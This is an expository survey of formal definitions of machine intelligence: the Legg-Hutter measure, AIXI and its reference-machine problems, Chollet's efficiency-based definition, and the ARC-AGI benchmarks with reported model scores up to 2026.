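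Legg and Hutter's definition gives credit for learning only to the extent that it brings rewards. An agent that learned everything about its surroundings but earned nothing from it would get no credit. In the game that pays 1/2 in the first round, an agent with the right move built in would beat one that discovered it after a single mistake. A high score still requires a great deal of adaptability, because no agent could do well across so many unfamiliar environments without learning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) sorts definitions of general AI by whether a system must be able to do tasks or to learn them, and is only partly right to say that Legg and Hutter emphasise ability over adaptability.

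Legg and Hutter think intelligence lies in adapting as quickly as the problem allows. Their formula gives a higher score to agents that adapt faster, but it doesn't separate that speed from what the agent knew at the start.

The result therefore depends on when the agent's history begins. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a language model's design and training method, scored over its whole life. A finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has had the same training data. Similarly, one could in principle apply the formula to Tom before he opened the algebra textbook, which would better measure his learning potential, or on the day of the exam, which would better measure his ability.

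### An able agent that doesn't want the reward

A brilliant engineer who doesn't care about points might take part in an experiment that awards them for solving puzzles. She could press buttons at random and spend the session redesigning a bridge in her head. If she ignored the rewards in every environment, her score would be about as low as that of someone who couldn't solve any of the puzzles, no matter how many environments were added.

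Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no goal, or no desire to use its intelligence to affect its environment, might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they say its intelligence would be "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence". *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) goes further and argues that intelligence requires motivation, because being able to accomplish goals is a core part of intelligence and motivation sets those goals.

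The reply is persuasive for an agent that would not pursue anything under any conditions, since it is hard to see what difference its intelligence could make. But the reply fails for the engineer, because the fact that one kind of reward doesn't bring out her intelligence doesn't mean that nothing could. Her intelligence is easy to observe at her office, and it has practical consequences for everyone who drives over her bridges. It might even show in the experiment if the experimenter offered her money instead of points.

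Legg and Hutter could answer that her real reward is whatever she cares about. They concede elsewhere that a reward is strictly an interpretation of the state of the world, and that in people this interpretation happens internally, as when someone feels pain on touching something hot. They say a more accurate framework would separate the goal system from both agent and environment, but they put it in the environment for simplicity. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) makes a similar point as a criticism, saying that an environment doesn't "give" rewards and its states are only better or worse relative to the agent's own goals.

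To compare agents fairly, a tester has to set them the same goals. If each agent were judged by its own goals, one that wanted only for time to pass would succeed perfectly in every environment without doing anything. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how to generalise AIXI to goals other than a sum of rewards, and even how to do without rewards, but this alone wouldn't provide a fair scale for comparison. The need for common goals is a better defence of Legg and Hutter's choice than their claim about practical consequences, though their choice makes the score a measure of how well an agent pursues the goals it is given.

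In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) extend Legg and Hutter's measure to include punishments, with rewards running from −1 to 1. Every environment then has a twin in which rewards and punishments are swapped. If the reference machine gives both twins the same complexity, an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly zero, because whatever it gains by luck in one environment it loses in the twin. An agent that consistently seeks out punishment scores below zero. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes zero as a reasonable score for an agent that ignores rewards.

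Alexander and Hutter then ask whether it would be better to drop the minus sign. A student who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test probably knows all the answers, since being wrong every time is as hard as being right every time. They conclude that the score with its sign measures performance, that the score without it measures an ability to push rewards consistently to either extreme, and that the two are equally valid. Dropping the sign gives credit for the ability of someone who deliberately does badly, but it doesn't help the engineer, whose score is zero either way.

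A high score shows that an agent can achieve goals across many environments, because the score is calculated from how well it does so. But an agent that has this ability and doesn't use it to pursue rewards gets the same low score as an agent that lacks it.

### Why a definition need not be a test

Nobody can calculate K in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence from the formula. Legg and Hutter reply that they set out to define intelligence, not to test it, and they compare their definition with the mathematical definition of randomness. Roughly, an infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity or, equivalently, if no program can compress it significantly. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. A sequence that passes them all may still have a regularity that the tests missed.

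If we defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed, and we would have to call it random. The digits of pi, for instance, do very well on standard tests of randomness, although a short program can produce them. Similarly, if we defined intelligence by a particular test, someone could build a machine for that test and nothing else. Legg and Hutter conclude that it is better to define the concept as clearly as possible and then look for better tests of it.

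This is a good argument for keeping definitions and tests apart, and it counts strongly against Boring's view that intelligence is what the tests measure, but it doesn't show that this definition is right. Mathematicians have more reason to trust their definition of randomness, because two different ideas, the absence of regularity and the impossibility of compression, turned out to describe the same sequences. The case for universal intelligence depends mainly on whether the original sentence was good and whether each step towards the formula was faithful to it.

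Intelligence is in one respect easier to test than randomness, because universal intelligence is a weighted average, which a tester can estimate from a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated programs from random symbols in a very simple programming language and used each one as an environment. Short programs turn up more often this way, so simple environments automatically counted for more. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for too long. They also used the first bit of each program to decide whether to reverse the rewards, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

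They tested most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs, in trials of up to 100,000 rounds. In the longest trials the agents ranked in the expected order, from one that tracked only each action's average reward up to a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials all the agents scored lower, and the approximation of AIXI, which learned slowly, lost its advantage.

Legg and Veness also had to drop the rule that an environment's rewards never total more than 1, because there was no practical way to know whether a random program met it. Instead, they gave each trial a fixed number of rounds. This meant choosing a time limit, which the definition had avoided, and the choice affected which agent did best.

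## Where the formal definition runs into trouble

Legg and Veness had to choose a programming language for their random environments as well as a time limit. The definition also leaves the choice of language open, because it doesn't specify the reference machine, which affects the length of each environment's shortest program. An environment that takes 20 bits to specify on one machine might take 200 on another, which would make its weight about 10⁵⁴ times smaller.

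The choice of universal machine matters less for strings of symbols. Any universal machine can run another's programs if it is given a translator of fixed length, so the complexity of a string can't differ between two machines by more than the length of the longer translator. The choice also does limited harm in prediction. A predictor with badly chosen starting weights makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because it sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed right and can correct itself. Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such protection. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if its starting weights steer it away from a good action, it may never learn that the action was good.

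### The dogmatic prior

A *prior* assigns a starting weight to each possible environment. Leike and Hutter show how to construct a prior that makes AIXI follow any given computable policy, however bad. Their version of the measure discounts later rewards and scales the total to between 0 and 1.

In the game with two fair coins, one foolish policy is to guess every time that no heads will come up, which wins only a quarter of the time. To make AIXI follow the foolish policy, start with an ordinary prior and treat the weighted mixture of all environments, M, as a single environment. Then add an environment N that behaves exactly like M as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure, N gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The new prior is

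½ × N + (ε/2) × M,

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. This is a legitimate prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight and the weights still add up to no more than 1.

With ε at 0.01, N has 100/101 of the total weight. While AIXI follows the policy, N and M produce the same observations and rewards with the same probabilities, so nothing AIXI observes can change their relative weights. Suppose that after many rounds the expected value of guessing no heads is 0.25. Any other guess would earn 0 in N and at most 1 in M, so its expected value is at most 1/101, or just under 0.01. AIXI therefore keeps guessing no heads, and could deviate only if the expected reward from following the policy fell to 0.01 or less. Leike and Hutter call this the *dogmatic prior*, because the threat of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

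The same construction can give almost any agent a nearly perfect score. An AIXI built with a given prior has the highest possible score under that prior. If the prior is dogmatic and ε is small enough, this AIXI does what the chosen policy does until the remaining rewards are too heavily discounted to matter, so the policy must score almost as high as AIXI. This works for every computable policy, including doing nothing.

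AIXI can also score near the bottom of the scale. This can happen if it is built with a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy and then scored with ordinary weights. It can also happen if AIXI stays the same and the scoring weights change. For example, 99 per cent of the weight could go to an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and reward 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

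Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Hutter, concludes that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". The theorem doesn't show that a do-nothing agent would score higher than a good learner under any ordinary programming language, but the definition allows reference machines under which it would. The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent therefore means only that AIXI scores highest under the weights it was built with.

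### Choosing a better machine

Allowing only natural machines is a difficult fix because it is hard to say what makes a machine unnatural. Leike and Hutter agree that the machine behind the dogmatic prior is unnatural. One proposed test is to require short translators, in both directions, between the chosen machine and some standard one. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the standard machine, the policy and ε, but a policy of doing nothing has a very short description. A limit on translator length would therefore have to be very strict to exclude this machine. It would also not settle which machine should be the standard.

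In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a standard. Roughly, he had all universal machines rate each other, so that a machine counted as natural if others could easily imitate it. He looked for a set of ratings that would stay stable when the machines applied them to one another, and found that no such set exists.

Alexander and Hutter propose a more modest requirement, that the machine treat rewards and punishments symmetrically, so that any agent that ignores rewards, including one that does nothing, scores zero. Anyone can modify a machine to meet this requirement by adding one bit to the start of each program that determines whether to swap rewards and punishments. Because this works even on a machine that makes chess unusually easy to program, the requirement rules out some machines but doesn't determine which one to use.

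They also suggest a more optimistic view, that the dependence on the machine reflects many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, one could pick a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. On such a machine, Deep Blue might well outrank the simple learning programs that Legg and Hutter placed above it. This seems a sensible way to use the formula, but it means giving up the claim to a single universal measure. It also requires another rule to exclude the dogmatic machines, since doing nothing shouldn't count as a kind of intelligence.

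The choice of reference machine matters because the formula combines an agent's results across all environments into one number. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that adding up weighted results assumes that success in one environment is comparable with success in another. If two agents are good at different things, the weights set by the machine determine which one counts as more intelligent.

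Some researchers have changed the agent instead. Leike proves that an agent using *Thompson sampling*, which picks one hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true, eventually does as well as possible in any environment in the class. The extra exploration lets it escape a bad prior. Leike and Hutter warn that, to get a guarantee of this kind, an agent may have to try actions that it already rates as very probably disastrous. It may also meet the standard by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad, because no agent could do better there. Better exploration also doesn't make the score objective, because the score is still an average with weights that someone has to choose.

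Genewein and colleagues note that many people consider the choice of universal machine irrelevant in the limit, because any such machine can imitate any other by running an added program of fixed length. They say the choice may still matter in practice. Leike and Hutter's result suggests that it matters in theory too, because the fixed length limits how much a poor choice can harm prediction but not how much it can harm action.

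### Are simple worlds the right ones to count?

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, Alexander's objection that environments of 100 bits or less determine almost all of an agent's score would still apply. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, he proposes comparing two agents by an election instead. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, and the winner is considered more intelligent.

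With a finite number of voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem would apply. It says that when there are at least three options, no voting rule can respect unanimous preferences and judge each pair of options separately unless one voter, a dictator, always gets their way. A dictator would be useless here because if a single environment decided every comparison, an agent that blindly repeated the right series of actions could tie with the best learner. But the voters here are environments, and there are infinitely many of them, so rules without a dictator exist. Such a rule uses a *free ultrafilter*, which specifies which collections of environments count as winning blocs. Alexander can then prove results that nobody has proved for Legg and Hutter's measure. One is that, for one way of forming teams, more intelligent members make a more intelligent team.

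One awkward feature of the method is that no one can write down the election's rule, because logicians have shown that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can exhibit one. Another is that no finite set of environments can form a winning bloc. There are only finitely many environments of 100 bits or less, so if each environment votes once, an agent could lose in every one of them and still win the election. Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments nearly all the influence, so the election is hard to see as an improvement for anyone who thinks an intelligent agent should be able to handle a coin game.

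In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski criticize the appeal to Occam's razor. They welcome the idea of judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but they find "simplicity" too vague to use and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more probable. They observe that simple and complex things exist together, as when particles combine into molecules, planets and galaxies.

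The charge of vagueness is only partly fair, because Kolmogorov complexity is precise once someone has picked a machine, though the choice of machine remains vague. The complaint that there is no reason to expect simplicity is more serious. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, replies that physical laws, other processes and living things generate the problems we meet, so patterns should be more common than pure randomness. He also points to the *no-free-lunch theorems*, by which no method does better than any other on average if all possible problems are equally probable. After ten zeros, for example, a one would be as likely as another zero, so noticing the pattern wouldn't help an agent. Learning is therefore useful only if the weights are unequal. This is a good argument against equal weights, but it doesn't single out Legg and Hutter's weighting, because many other unequal weightings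 would also make learning useful.

Without weights on environments, nobody could call any agent in this framework less intelligent than any other. Dominitz and Manski describe a first step that nearly all decision theorists accept, which is to reject any action that is *dominated*, meaning that some other action does at least as well in every possible environment and better in at least one. Applying this test to whole policies requires no prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that no policy is dominated across all computable environments. Whenever a rival policy acts differently, some environment rewards the first policy forever from that point and punishes the rival. A critic of Legg and Hutter's weights therefore has to offer different ones or a smaller set of environments.

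A smaller set might seem natural anyway, because most computable environments will never exist. Alexander answers with the example of a chess champion trapped on the sinking *Titanic*. She will almost certainly never play again, but we might still think her skill counts towards her intelligence. The example supports counting situations a person won't meet, as Jaster's account of ability also does. But because chess is a game people play, the example doesn't support counting every situation a program could describe.

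### Unlimited computing and an agent outside its world

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and Legg and Hutter replied that a definition need not be a test. A program can still approach the complexity of a given string. It runs more and more candidate programs for longer and longer, keeps the shortest one that has printed the string so far, and eventually settles on the correct length, though nobody can tell when it has done so. Leike proves that no program can approach AIXI's exact behaviour even in this way, though it is possible for agents that come within any chosen margin of AIXI's performance.

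Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's choices for every history of up to, say, a million steps in a table. If the discounting makes later rewards negligible, an agent that reads its actions from the table scores almost as high as AIXI. This agent is another version of Block's lookup machine. That wouldn't trouble Legg and Hutter, but it shows how little the score depends on the computing resources an agent uses. A table many times larger than the universe wouldn't lower the score. Neither would taking a billion years over each move, because the environment waits for the next action.

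Pei Wang, a computer scientist, defines intelligence as a system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources" (quoted in Joseph Chen, *On the universal definition of intelligence*, 2026). Wang judges adaptation by effort rather than outcome, so a system that fails can still be intelligent if it makes the fullest use of what it has. AIXI has all the computing power it could need, so its perfect choices wouldn't count as intelligence by this definition. In a 2018 survey of specialists by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis, 56 per cent of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with Wang's definition, more than with any of the other eight.

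Legg and Hutter have replied that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller. This is persuasive about size but less so about time, since someone who needs a year to solve a puzzle that others solve in a minute does seem less intelligent. Wang's definition handles such cases better, but it gives no formula for comparing two systems, and it isn't obvious how an examiner would measure whether a system had made the most of its resources. Researchers have reason to prefer Legg and Hutter's definition if they want a theoretical upper limit, and Wang's if they want to understand minds that could exist.

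The formula also treats the agent as separate from its environment, so nothing in the environment can change how the agent chooses. A real robot can overheat or lose a circuit board, and someone can reprogram it. Its policy, which is all the formula scores, therefore depends partly on its surroundings.

The separation causes a further problem for AIXI. AIXI isn't computable, but the environments it considers are, so none of them can contain it. As Genewein and colleagues put it, AIXI can't consider itself or other AIXIs as part of the world. Two AIXIs playing a game would each try to predict an opponent that fits none of their hypotheses. Leike's thesis offers a solution for multiple agents by defining a class of possible environments large enough to include agents that reason about that same class. Agents that use Thompson sampling over this class eventually settle into a near-equilibrium,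 in which none could gain much by changing its strategy alone. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) goes further and gives a theory of agents embedded in a shared world. Both proposals revise the ideal agent, but the standard formula still scores a fixed policy.

### Tests built from the definition

The idea of measuring intelligence by complexity is older than the formula. In the late 1990s, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues devised the *C-test*, in which people continue a series of letters. One easy item is a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because the series alternates between letters going forward two at a time and letters going backward one at a time.

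Ordinary IQ tests contain similar items, but psychologists determine how hard those are by counting how many people get them right. In the C-test, a program generates the series, and their difficulty is calculated using a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that counts running time as well as program length. In the basic version, each doubling of the running time adds as much to the complexity score as one extra bit of program. This makes the measure computable, because a search can stop once the contribution from running time alone exceeds the best total score found so far. It also shows that this approach can take the amount of computation into account.

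Hernández-Orallo reports that people did worse on C-test items with higher calculated difficulty, and that their results correlated with their IQ test scores. These results were encouraging because nobody had adjusted the difficulties to fit human answers. But in 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe showed that a program of fewer than a thousand lines, which nobody considered intelligent, could score respectably on several IQ tests. The C-test is similar enough to those tests that this finding made it less promising as a test for machines too.

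Hernández-Orallo and Dowe later turned to interactive environments. Their *anytime test*, proposed in 2010, was meant for any person, animal or machine, present or future. It begins with very simple environments and adjusts the difficulty and pace to the subject. The examiner can stop at any moment, and a longer session gives a more reliable score. Most randomly generated environments fail to distinguish between agents, because every agent gets the same reward or gets stuck after a few steps. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore used only environments in which no mistake is fatal. This restriction makes the test practical but departs from the formula, which gives full weight to environments where a mistake can be fatal.

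Legg and Veness had stayed closer to the formula, but they tested only programs. Hernández-Orallo argues that a test meant to measure general intelligence must be given to people or animals as well, because otherwise its results can't contradict what we already know.

In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues made such a comparison, using simplified environments from the anytime test. They gave people and a program called Q-learning the same tasks through different interfaces. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and corrects them as it goes. This standard algorithm is a few lines long and can't hold a conversation or learn a new board game from the rules, but it scored close to the people. Hernández-Orallo writes that the results looked consistent for each group separately but made less sense together.

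The test probably missed most of what makes people intelligent. The alternative is that people are hardly more intelligent than Q-learning, and there is far too much evidence against that. Hernández-Orallo blames the test's limitations. The patterns were simple and free of noise, the difficulty didn't adapt to the subject, no task built on an earlier one, and no other agents took part. Abstract tasks also keep people from using much of what they know about the world, which doesn't affect Q-learning because it starts with no such knowledge.

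Some of these limitations come partly from the formula. It gives most of its weight to simple environments, and a randomly generated environment will almost never contain another agent to bargain or compete with. Adding richer patterns and social situations would probably let the test separate people from Q-learning, but only by departing from the formula's weights. The experiment was too small and too simplified to refute the definition, but it gives a reason to doubt that a test faithful to the formula, and short enough for people to take, would rank people and machines sensibly.

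### The definition in 2026

Nobody uses the formula to grade current AI systems. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind keep it as a conceptual scale, but their working definitions compare AI with people. They define human-level AI as AI that does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as AI that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010. They suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of current or future human interest, but warn that AIXI would lose many of its guarantees under a strict limit. They also expect real systems to be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, which a single score would hide.

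Chen compares six definitions of intelligence, based on IQ tests, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to environments, learning efficiently and predicting. He takes his criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that science often has to replace a vague everyday concept with a sharper one. The everyday concept of fish, for example, once included whales and seals, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower one that proved more useful. Carnap thought a replacement should be similar enough to the old concept, exact, fruitful for further research and simple, but that it made no sense to call it true or false.

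Chen groups Legg and Hutter's definition with Wang's as definitions based on adaptation. He rates it highly for simplicity but finds it much too broad, because it would include tardigrades, which survive freezing, and some viruses, which can infect several species. Hardly anyone calls either intelligent. He adds that the definition gives too little weight to planning for the future, and that nobody can test an agent in every environment. He prefers a definition that combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it.

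The first two objections apply more to the word "adaptation" than to the formula. A tardigrade's toughness would earn it no reward in a coin game or a maze. The formula also adds up rewards over the whole interaction, so it favours an agent that gives up a little now for more later, as in the game with the slide. The definition is hard to test, but under Chen's own criteria this counts against its fruitfulness, and a definition can be weak in that respect and still be useful for theory.

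Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, starts from the difference between memorising answers and having a method for producing them. Choi defines a system's *intelligence density* as

log N ÷ C,

where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the length in bits of its full description. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly. A table of the 100 products of single-digit numbers takes about 700 bits, so its density is about 0.01, and larger tables do worse because their length grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of entries. A program for long multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers become, so its density rises without limit. Choi says that such a system *knows* multiplication. By this measure Block's lookup machine has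 almost no intelligence, and neither would a table of AIXI's choices, despite its nearly perfect score from Legg and Hutter.

The distinction between knowing and memorising also depends less on the choice of reference machine than Legg and Hutter's scores do, since adding a fixed number of bits to C doesn't affect whether the density keeps rising. But the formula counts independent outputs whether they are right or wrong. A program that multiplied two numbers and always added one would have practically the same density as a correct program. Choi accepts this, calling a system that generalises wrongly "poorly calibrated" rather than unintelligent, and treats correctness as a separate question that depends on the subject. He also concedes that a source of truly random symbols would technically pass, so his account of meaning and knowledge requires outputs to be correct as well as independent.

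Choi regards Legg and Hutter's measure as a complement to his own, which describes what one fixed method can do within a subject. He reads theirs as describing how well a system can find or adapt a method for each new environment.

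## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't separate how quickly an agent learns from what it knew at the start. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) bases its definition on that distinction. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, complained that the field still judged AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. A developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data.

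A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using an ability that would have served for many other things too. We can't infer the same ability from a chess program's strength, which may come from its engineers' insight or from millions of practice games. Critics of AI have often responded to a machine's latest success by saying that the machine wasn't really thinking, and others have accused them of moving the goalposts. Chollet sides with the critics. In his view, skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence in a machine unless the task is itself to learn a wide range of new tasks.

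He accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the system to do a particular task. For example, someone buying a chess program to play against doesn't need to care how it learned.

### Chollet's formula

In Chollet's set-up, a system receives examples of a task and feedback during a training phase. It then produces a *skill program*, a frozen version of its ability at that task, which an evaluator tests in new situations. Chollet attributes skill to this program and intelligence to the system that produced it.

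Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill, and let K(S) be its length in bits. K(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given X as input. This length is small if X contains most of S.

*Priors* are the share of S that the system contains before training:

priors = (K(S) − K(S | untrained system)) ÷ K(S)

Only relevant knowledge counts. Loading a system with cookery books adds next to nothing to its priors about chess.

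*Experience* is the relevant information that the system receives in training and doesn't already have, added up step by step:

experience = Σ (K(S | system so far) − K(S | system so far, new data)) ÷ K(S)

Lessons that repeat what a system has already absorbed add nothing. But if a slow learner fails to absorb a lesson, the same information counts again when the lesson is repeated.

*Generalisation difficulty* measures how far a good solution goes beyond what the training examples call for. If R is the shortest program that does as well as possible on those examples, then

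generalisation difficulty = K(S | R, untrained system) ÷ K(S)

Chollet gives the example of a learner who must label numbers after seeing −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit these examples is to label numbers above zero "true" and all others "false". If the next number is −0.1 and its correct label is "true", that rule gets it wrong, but a longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. If the shortest rule had also worked on that number, the difficulty would have been zero.

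The whole formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × required skill × Σ P(C) × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)],

where C is a *curriculum*, meaning one possible course of training, and P(C) is its probability. The sum runs over the curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system that gets there only half the time earns about half the credit. The set of tasks is the *scope*, and each task's value reflects how much it matters to whoever is measuring. Two systems need the same scope for a fair comparison. Otherwise, one that could learn only a single task might outscore a versatile one.

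Suppose the shortest good program for a card game is 1,000 bits long, and three systems all end up winning 90 per cent of their games. The other figures are assumed:

| System | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Programmed player | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

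The quick learner and the slow learner both start with 200 bits of the solution and see the same examples. The quick learner needs 800 bits of new information. The slow learner misses so much that it has to see the examples several times, and it needs 3,800 bits, counting repeats, to play equally well. They end up with the same skill, but the quick learner scores four times as high.

The developer of the programmed player wrote 900 bits of the solution into it, so it needed hardly any training. Its priors and experience add up to the same total as the quick learner's. But generalisation difficulty can't exceed the share of the solution that a system lacked at the start, which for this player is a tenth. Built-in knowledge therefore counts against a system in two ways, by raising its priors and lowering the generalisation difficulty.

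### What an evaluator can measure

An evaluator can measure skill by testing, estimate how often a system reaches the required level by training it many times, and count the examples, moves or hours it uses. The evaluator also chooses the scope and the values. Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty are all defined using Kolmogorov complexity (K), which can't be computed in general and depends on the choice of reference machine. Nobody knows the shortest good program for any interesting task, either.

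Chollet concedes that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, at a level of skill that all of them can reach. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience on average to reach that level.

A less obvious problem with generalisation difficulty is that the formula gives no credit for finding the right rule when it is also the shortest one that fits the examples, as it often is. Working out an unfamiliar rule from three examples would seem intelligent even then. Chollet accepts the lack of credit because he thinks such a task involves no real uncertainty. But the learner can't know beforehand that the shortest rule will hold, and finding it may take a great deal of ingenuity.

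### The grid puzzles

Since the formula's denominator is hard to measure, Chollet designed a test that tries to hold it fixed. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker gets a new first grid and must construct the second, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. In one task the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another it is to slide a red shape until it touches a blue one.

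Everyone gets the same few examples of each rule, which limits experience. To control priors, Chollet relied on *core knowledge*, a theory in developmental psychology about what humans know from birth. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, along with basic counting and geometry. The tasks use no words or symbols that anyone would have to learn. Every task has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 tasks private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

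The score is the percentage of tasks solved, so it measures skill. It indicates efficiency only if test-takers have similar priors and experience.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, runs competitions on these tasks. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent by trying a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry of 2024 reached 53.5 per cent with a model that trained further during the test. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, made the first real progress. Chollet announced o3's result that December as a breakthrough.

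In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the grids but combined several rules in each task. People take about 300 seconds to solve each task, compared with 30 for the first version. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in that year's competition solved 24 per cent of the tasks, at $0.20 per task. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic had passed 90 per cent by July 2026.

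The foundation doubts that such scores still measure what it wanted to measure. A developer can have a model generate grid puzzles, solve them, check the solutions, train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. Even a private task will then resemble puzzles the model has trained on. The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which matches ARC's colour code, even though it received the grids as numbers and the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours. This is strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that training raised its score. Chollet's formula would count such training as priors and reduce the credit for each task, while the percentage score gives full credit regardless.

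Some much smaller systems resemble the quick learner in the card game. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small model that scored 44 per cent after being trained from scratch on only ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. In July 2026 Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial language model, scored 53.5 per cent on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The scores are fairly close, given how much more training a commercial model gets. But Vakde's model can only do ARC puzzles, and part of its efficiency comes from a design suited to them.

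The doubt about generalisation difficulty also applies to another small system. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that fit the examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task. On the tasks it solved, a short rule that fitted the examples was also the right one. These tasks would therefore seem to have little generalisation difficulty under Chollet's formula, and solving them would earn little credit, even though he designed the benchmark to measure the intelligence that the formula defines.

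### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the older puzzles with simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. Unlike the puzzles, which provided all the relevant information at the start, the games require the player to decide what to find out. There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones, which are designed to work differently from the public ones.

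The number of actions a player takes serves as a rough measure of experience. *VISTA* (2026), which presents software for playing such games, gives the formula that the official scorer applies to each completed level:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h ÷ a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Squaring the ratio makes blind trial and error nearly worthless.

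Later levels carry more weight, because they combine what the player should have learned earlier. In a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6 ÷ 15, or 40 per cent. If it took twice as many actions on those levels, it would score 10 per cent.

To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game and took roughly the median number of actions among those who completed each level. People who got stuck on a level don't affect its baseline, so the standard is probably somewhat higher than typical human performance. The foundation kept only games that at least two of the ten could finish. Its claim that humans can solve all the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

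The score counts only actions in the game. A model may reason for any length of time between moves, so the score measures how efficiently the model uses experience, not how much computing it needs. The foundation reports the cost separately.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

At the launch in March 2026, the highest-scoring general-purpose model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

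In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one scaffold and 99.9 per cent with another. The lower score came from the standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The higher score came from a *provider adapter*, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, testing cost about $26,100 with the standard scaffold and $18,800 with the adapter, or about $475 and $340 for each of the 55 private games used to test commercial models. The human testers cost about $13 per game they attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one they finished.

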